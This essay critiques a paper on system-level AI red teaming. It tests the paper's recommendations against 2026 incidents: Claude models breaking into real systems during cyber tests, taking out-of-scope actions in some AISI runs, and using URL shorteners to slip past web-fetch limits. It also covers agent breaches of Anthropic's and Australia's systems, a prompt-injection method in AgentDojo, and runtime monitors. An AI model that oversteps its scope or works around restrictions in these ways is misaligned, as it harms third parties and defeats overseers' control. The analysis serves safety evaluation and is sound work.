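### Is this just risk management?

There seems to be no published criticism of the paper, but an obvious objection is that most of what the macro level covers is already somebody's job. Operations engineers test backups and simulate heavy traffic, lawyers set rules for keeping data, and quality assurance staff check software before release. Engineers also have a long-established method, failure mode and effects analysis, for listing how a product could fail and what would prevent it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) applies the method to failures in data, models, tools, human and organisational processes, and governance, as well as to attacks. It covers nearly the whole macro level without using the term, with examples such as unclear rules about when to call in a superior and staff who trust automation too much.

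Majumdar and colleagues compare red teaming to acceptance testing, the final check that software does what its users need. The Army school's director called red teaming "a form of risk management for the human brain".

Broadening the term "red teaming" makes it less informative. If checking a backup counts as red teaming, a company can truthfully say it red teamed a product that nobody tried to attack. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), people already use "AI red teaming" so broadly that it is hard to frame an argument about it, and the paper discusses only jailbreaking in detail.

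The best reply is that a red team adds independent challenge and an assumption of failure. Inie and colleagues quote a definition of red teaming that begins with "the independent application" of critical thinking techniques. UFMCS separates the premortem from risk analysis because a premortem starts by assuming that the plan has already failed. A training sheet from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, *pre mortem*, gives Klein's reason: people who worry about what could go wrong still assume, without noticing, that the plan will work, which limits what they think of.

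The website agent illustrates the difference. Suppose the department deletes old conversations after 90 days, as its lawyers require, and its engineers regularly confirm that they can restore a backup. Both checks pass, but a team that started by assuming a deleted address had leaked might realise that restoring an old backup also restores the deleted conversations.

This reply supports a stricter proposal than the paper's. Majumdar and colleagues don't require the macro-level team to be independent of the project. Their central question is what "we" did or failed to do, and the finance, legal and security staff in their example may be the same people who approve the plan. They also don't make clear what counts as red teaming. The premortem is a red team's tool in the blog post, but in the preprint it is part of a larger risk and security effort that also includes red teaming. Neither version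 makes clear whether the engineer who tests the backup is red teaming. It would be simpler to leave routine checks with the people who already do them and have an independent red team look for what those checks would miss.

Majumdar and colleagues tell organisations to rank the problems they find by risk, but don't say how much to spend, how to prioritise the seven stages or when to stop. The calculation for the website agent suggests deciding what the agent can read and send before running thousands of test prompts, because those decisions determine which of the model's failures can hurt anyone.

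Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) have since proposed a stopping rule for one part of the work, in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. A developer can fix or plan for the failures it has seen, so the remaining worry is a kind it hasn't seen. The developer runs the system on tasks like those it expects in real use and records whether each one produces a new kind of failure. After every task, the method gives an upper limit on the chance that the next one will do so. The department could stop when this limit falls below 1%, for example. Ordinary statistical limits become unreliable if testers keep checking them and stop at a convenient moment, but Li and colleagues designed theirs to remain valid. On records of real coding-agent sessions, their method produced tighter limits than simpler ones did.

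The rule doesn't weigh severity, so a new kind of trivial error counts as much as a new kind of leak unless the developer defines failure more narrowly. It also depends on the test tasks resembling future use, or differing from it in a known way, whereas an attacker deliberately looks for unusual inputs. And it requires a working system, so the department can't use it to decide when to end a premortem.

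## Do the paper's six recommendations address real failures?

Majumdar and colleagues add a meta level of red teaming, which is meant to coordinate premortems of plans with prompt-based tests of models. It is also meant to address risks that arise when models, people, organisations and other software interact. The meta level consists of six recommendations and has no exercise of its own. The recommendations are to adopt systems theory, pair red teaming with other testing, set up coordinated disclosure, pass findings between levels, write threat models for interacting agents, and monitor for changes in behaviour.

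In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' computers during tests, and one breached an Australian government portal. A startup also used agents to get into an AI company's business systems. These incidents are a fair check on the recommendations because Majumdar and colleagues wrote the paper before any of them happened.

### Systems theory

The first recommendation draws on *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), a position paper by Miehling and colleagues. The paper argues that developers focus on individual models and therefore underestimate what agents can do and the risks they pose. An agent reasons, acts, senses the result and adapts. This loop is connected to larger loops between the agent and people, other agents and its surroundings. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to map these loops and look for weaknesses that appear only when the parts interact.

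The 2026 incidents include failures of this kind. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its model Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened during tests of its hacking ability, which the same outside partner had built. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. Its usual safeguards against hacking were off, as is standard in such tests. Prompting Claude on its own would have shown that it could attack computers, but the harm also required the internet connection. An engineer could have found that connection without systems theory, by trying to load an outside web page from inside the test environment.

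The internet connection was only part of the cause, as a separate case shows. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. Internet access made the harm possible, but the model stayed within the scope in the other 34 runs.

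Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used URL shortening services to evade limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal.

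The URL shorteners are the best example of the kind of failure the first recommendation addresses. Claude used an ordinary public shortening service to get around a limit in its tool. Someone inspecting the tool alone could easily have concluded that the limit worked. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. That keeps Claude away from real websites during those evaluations but does not remove its tendency to work around restrictions, which also appeared in everyday internal use.

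"Map the interactions" is still too vague to carry out because it doesn't specify which interactions to test or what would count as a failure. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, make one of these interactions measurable, the one between an agent and the material it reads. For example, they hide text in a bill that instructs the agent to send money to an attacker, and they list, in order, the tool calls the attack would need. Then they score how far through the list the agent gets, even if the attack fails, and use the scores to train another model to write better attacks.

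Zhu and Yang tried the method on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. Their attacks succeeded 41.8% of the time on average, against 34.9% for the best rival method. The scores also captured partial progress that a test recording only successes would have missed. One simple kind of injected instruction never succeeded, yet in the messaging tasks it got an average of 24% of the way to success.

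The main target was a small model that completed only 30.8% of its ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking it. Attacks on an even smaller model succeeded just 0.1% of the time, but that model completed only 10.2% of its ordinary tasks and was probably too incompetent to carry out the attacker's instructions. The final tests used only 141 combinations of task and attack, 16 of them in messaging. The method examines more than a model's answers, but the simulation has no clerk who might question a strange payment.

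### Other testing and long-term effects

In their second recommendation, Majumdar and colleagues adopt CISA's view that AI red teaming is one part of software testing (TEVV). CISA argues that the problems supposedly peculiar to AI are old ones. In the 1980s, for example, a software flaw in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine led to several deaths. The flaw was a race condition, in which operations happen in the wrong order. Such errors can be hard to reproduce, so software testers have long dealt with intermittent failures.

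CISA is less convincing when it calls all software "fundamentally probabilistic". It cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can determine in advance how every program will behave. This limits what anyone can prove, even about programs that do exactly the same thing every time. The theorem doesn't help testers decide how many times to repeat a prompt before trusting the result.

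CISA also defines AI red teaming as a third-party evaluation, which rules out the staff who question their own department's plan for a website agent. Majumdar and colleagues adopt CISA's classification without mentioning this conflict.

Under the same recommendation, red teams should study "second-order effects", an idea from *Reality Check* (2025) by Schwartz and colleagues. First-order effects are immediate outputs, such as a wrong or offensive answer. Second-order effects are longer-term consequences, such as changes in how people behave or what jobs they do. For example, the website agent might answer most questions so well that the department employs fewer clerks, and two years later nobody remembers how to handle an unusual application. A red team can imagine this outcome but can't observe it in a two-week exercise. To measure it, researchers would have to follow the department for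 years and compare it with similar departments that had no agent. That research would be useful, but there is no benefit in calling it red teaming.

Schwartz is also an author of a study of public red teaming, which at least brings in people from outside the company. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe three exercises held in late 2024:

| Exercise | Participants | What they tested |
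|---|---|---|
| US online pilot | 457 adults living in the United States | Three language models, in scenarios about meal planning, travel advice and film spoilers |
| Event at the CAMLIS conference | A team drawn from the pilot's 30 highest scorers | Office software that used generative AI, from four owners |
| Singapore challenge | People taking part in person and online | Bias across nine countries and languages |

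Kennedy and colleagues say that such exercises can deliver meaningful results and that other countries could copy them. They give no figures for what the participants found, so it is unclear whether 457 members of the public found anything a small professional team would have missed. Choosing the highest scorers for the second event also favoured people who are good at breaking models, who may be unlike the people who use office software. The US pilot didn't test second-order effects, because all its scenarios concerned immediate outputs.

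### Coordinated disclosure

The third recommendation is the most concrete. Majumdar and colleagues take it from *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) by Longpre and colleagues. A flaw in one AI model may also affect others, and several organisations may have to act before anyone makes it public. Majumdar and colleagues therefore want a standard form for reporting flaws, rules of engagement for testers, and a "safe harbor" that protects those who act in good faith. Coordination centres would label each report and send it to that label's subscribers. Meta could subscribe to reports about its model Llama 3.3, and a government agency to reports about cybersecurity. An organisation could write the form and the rules this month, but the centres would need money and wide cooperation.

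A dispute in October 2026 shows why the rules matter. Cathedral, a security startup, told Anthropic that its own AI agents had taken less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salaries and internal messages. According to Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, Anthropic said the researchers had first spent several days failing to break into its software directly. They got in through business software made by other companies. Anthropic confirmed that they reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said they did not reach users' conversations, source code or models.

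Testing Claude would not have revealed this route, but an ordinary cybersecurity red team could have found it. The case therefore supports looking beyond the model. It provides little evidence about how to red team an AI product, because the agents broke into office systems that any large company might have.

A Chinese account of the Washington Post's reporting, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), adds that Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic kept the affected software switched off until the suppliers confirmed a repair. Other companies use the same software, so a private report to Anthropic alone would have left them exposed. Coordinated disclosure is meant to prevent this. It already works for conventional software, but the case doesn't show whether a similar network could handle flaws in a model's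 behaviour, which may have no clear repair.

Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic accuses the startup of breaking the rules by not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible. Both claims could be true. A promise to protect good-faith testers would not have resolved the dispute, because the companies disagree partly about whether Cathedral acted in good faith. Requiring testers to log all their agents' actions and hand over the log would have left the companies less to disagree about.

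According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme in June, and the government did not learn of it until September. The dates alone don't show whether OpenAI was slow to disclose the breach or its monitoring failed to detect it until much later. The disclosure system that Majumdar and colleagues propose deals mainly with flaws that testers find, so it would need a separate deadline for telling the victims of an incident.

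Disclosing too much can also do harm. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations whose websites Claude had misused, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It notified each government agency involved. A coordination centre could have privately passed the technical details to other website owners with the same weakness.

### Feedback and threat models

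For the fourth recommendation, the exchange of findings between levels, Majumdar and colleagues cite Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), a book on safety in complex systems. Leveson also co-wrote the Therac-25 investigation that CISA cites. The recommendation is easy to carry out because it requires little more than a meeting and a record of who will act on each finding. The record must also state exactly what the testers examined. Three days after the date of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that the red teaming had covered only one key component of its monitoring system. A manager who had read the first version might have trusted the monitoring too much.

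In their fifth recommendation, Majumdar and colleagues call for threat models that cover interactions between agents. They warn that agents that share predictions, and their confidence in them, could develop "metacognitive awareness", meaning some awareness of their own thinking, which an attacker might then exploit. This is speculation. They cite only the position paper by Miehling and colleagues for it, and they don't describe any test that would show whether a group of agents had acquired such awareness.

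A red team can run a narrower test that doesn't require a theory of machine self-awareness. Suppose the website agent sends an application deadline, with a stated confidence of 95%, to a second agent that books appointments. The second agent might skip its usual check because the stated confidence is high. A tester could plant a wrong deadline with a high confidence attached and see whether the mistake spreads.

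Real cases are a better place to start. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog collects case studies to make abstract threat models more concrete. In them, agents alter records, hide a code change, mislabel a transcript or coach a person acting on their behalf. A tester can look for each of these actions in a log.

### Monitoring after launch

The last recommendation is to continue red teaming for as long as the system is in use. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to watch for gradual changes in behaviour as well as technical faults. They again suggest that agents may develop better reasoning and metacognitive awareness by interacting with their surroundings. But behaviour can also drift for more ordinary reasons, such as a supplier replacing the model with a new version or someone editing the pages that the agent reads. An agent can also become wrong without changing, for example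 if it keeps quoting last year's fee after the fee has changed.

The department could monitor its agent by having clerks mark its answers to a random sample of visitors' questions each month. The sample has to be fairly large. If the share of correct answers fell from 96% in the first month to 92% in the second, the drop could easily be due to chance with 200 questions a month, but chance would very rarely produce it with 1,000.

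None of the 2026 incidents is clearly a case of drift. They involved single harmful actions, and the difficulty was noticing them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, records of what the model did, and found three break-ins. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluation group, and found a fourth break-in, from January, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

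Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the four known cases and no others as serious. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a reviewer that catches only half of such cases would still find all four known ones about one time in 16. Claude was also reviewing other versions of itself, so it may have shared their blind spots.

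Searching old records finds an action only after it has happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors tests as they run. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets internet access, the program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Zhu and Yang built a monitor that compares an agent's actions with those in earlier attacks. In their simulated tasks, it reduced the success rate of every attack method they tested to nearly zero, and the agent still did its normal work. Both tools look for dangerous actions and would miss the outdated fee, so an organisation also needs the monthly sample.

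### Comparing results

Several of these recommendations assume that an organisation can tell whether its defences have improved. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (January 2026) shows how easily this number can mislead. In one published study, a new jailbreaking method had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%. But for each harmful request, the researchers collected 392 responses with the new method and used a scoring program to pick the most promising one, while they collected only one response with the older method. Repetition alone favours the new method, as it favoured the attacker of the website agent. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 98%.

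The grader can distort the comparison too. Researchers often use another model to judge whether an attack has worked. If *α* is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is:

*measured rate* = *t* × *α* + *f* × (1 − *α*)

Here *t* is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time against two systems. On the first system the judge has *t* = 0.76 and *f* = 0.16, and on the second *t* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.30. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured success rate is 46% for the first and 60% for the second. A company that changed its model and saw the measured rate fall from 60% to 46% might therefore still have a model that attacks succeed against as often as before.

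These problems would also affect any comparison of system-level and model-level red teaming. None of the incidents provides one, and neither do the studies by Zhu and Yang or by Kennedy and colleagues. The incidents show that serious failures can start outside the model, but they don't show whether a broader red team would have found them beforehand or what it would have missed by spending less time on the model.

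A direct test would give two teams the same AI system, the same number of hours and equally experienced members. One team would test only the model, while the other could examine anything from the original plan to the backups. Independent judges could then count the confirmed flaws and rate their severity without knowing which team had reported them. Attack success rates would be the wrong measure because they can't be calculated for flaws such as an open network connection or a missing deadline for telling victims. The organisers would have to repeat the test on several systems, since a single product might have a safe model and careless access rules, or the reverse.
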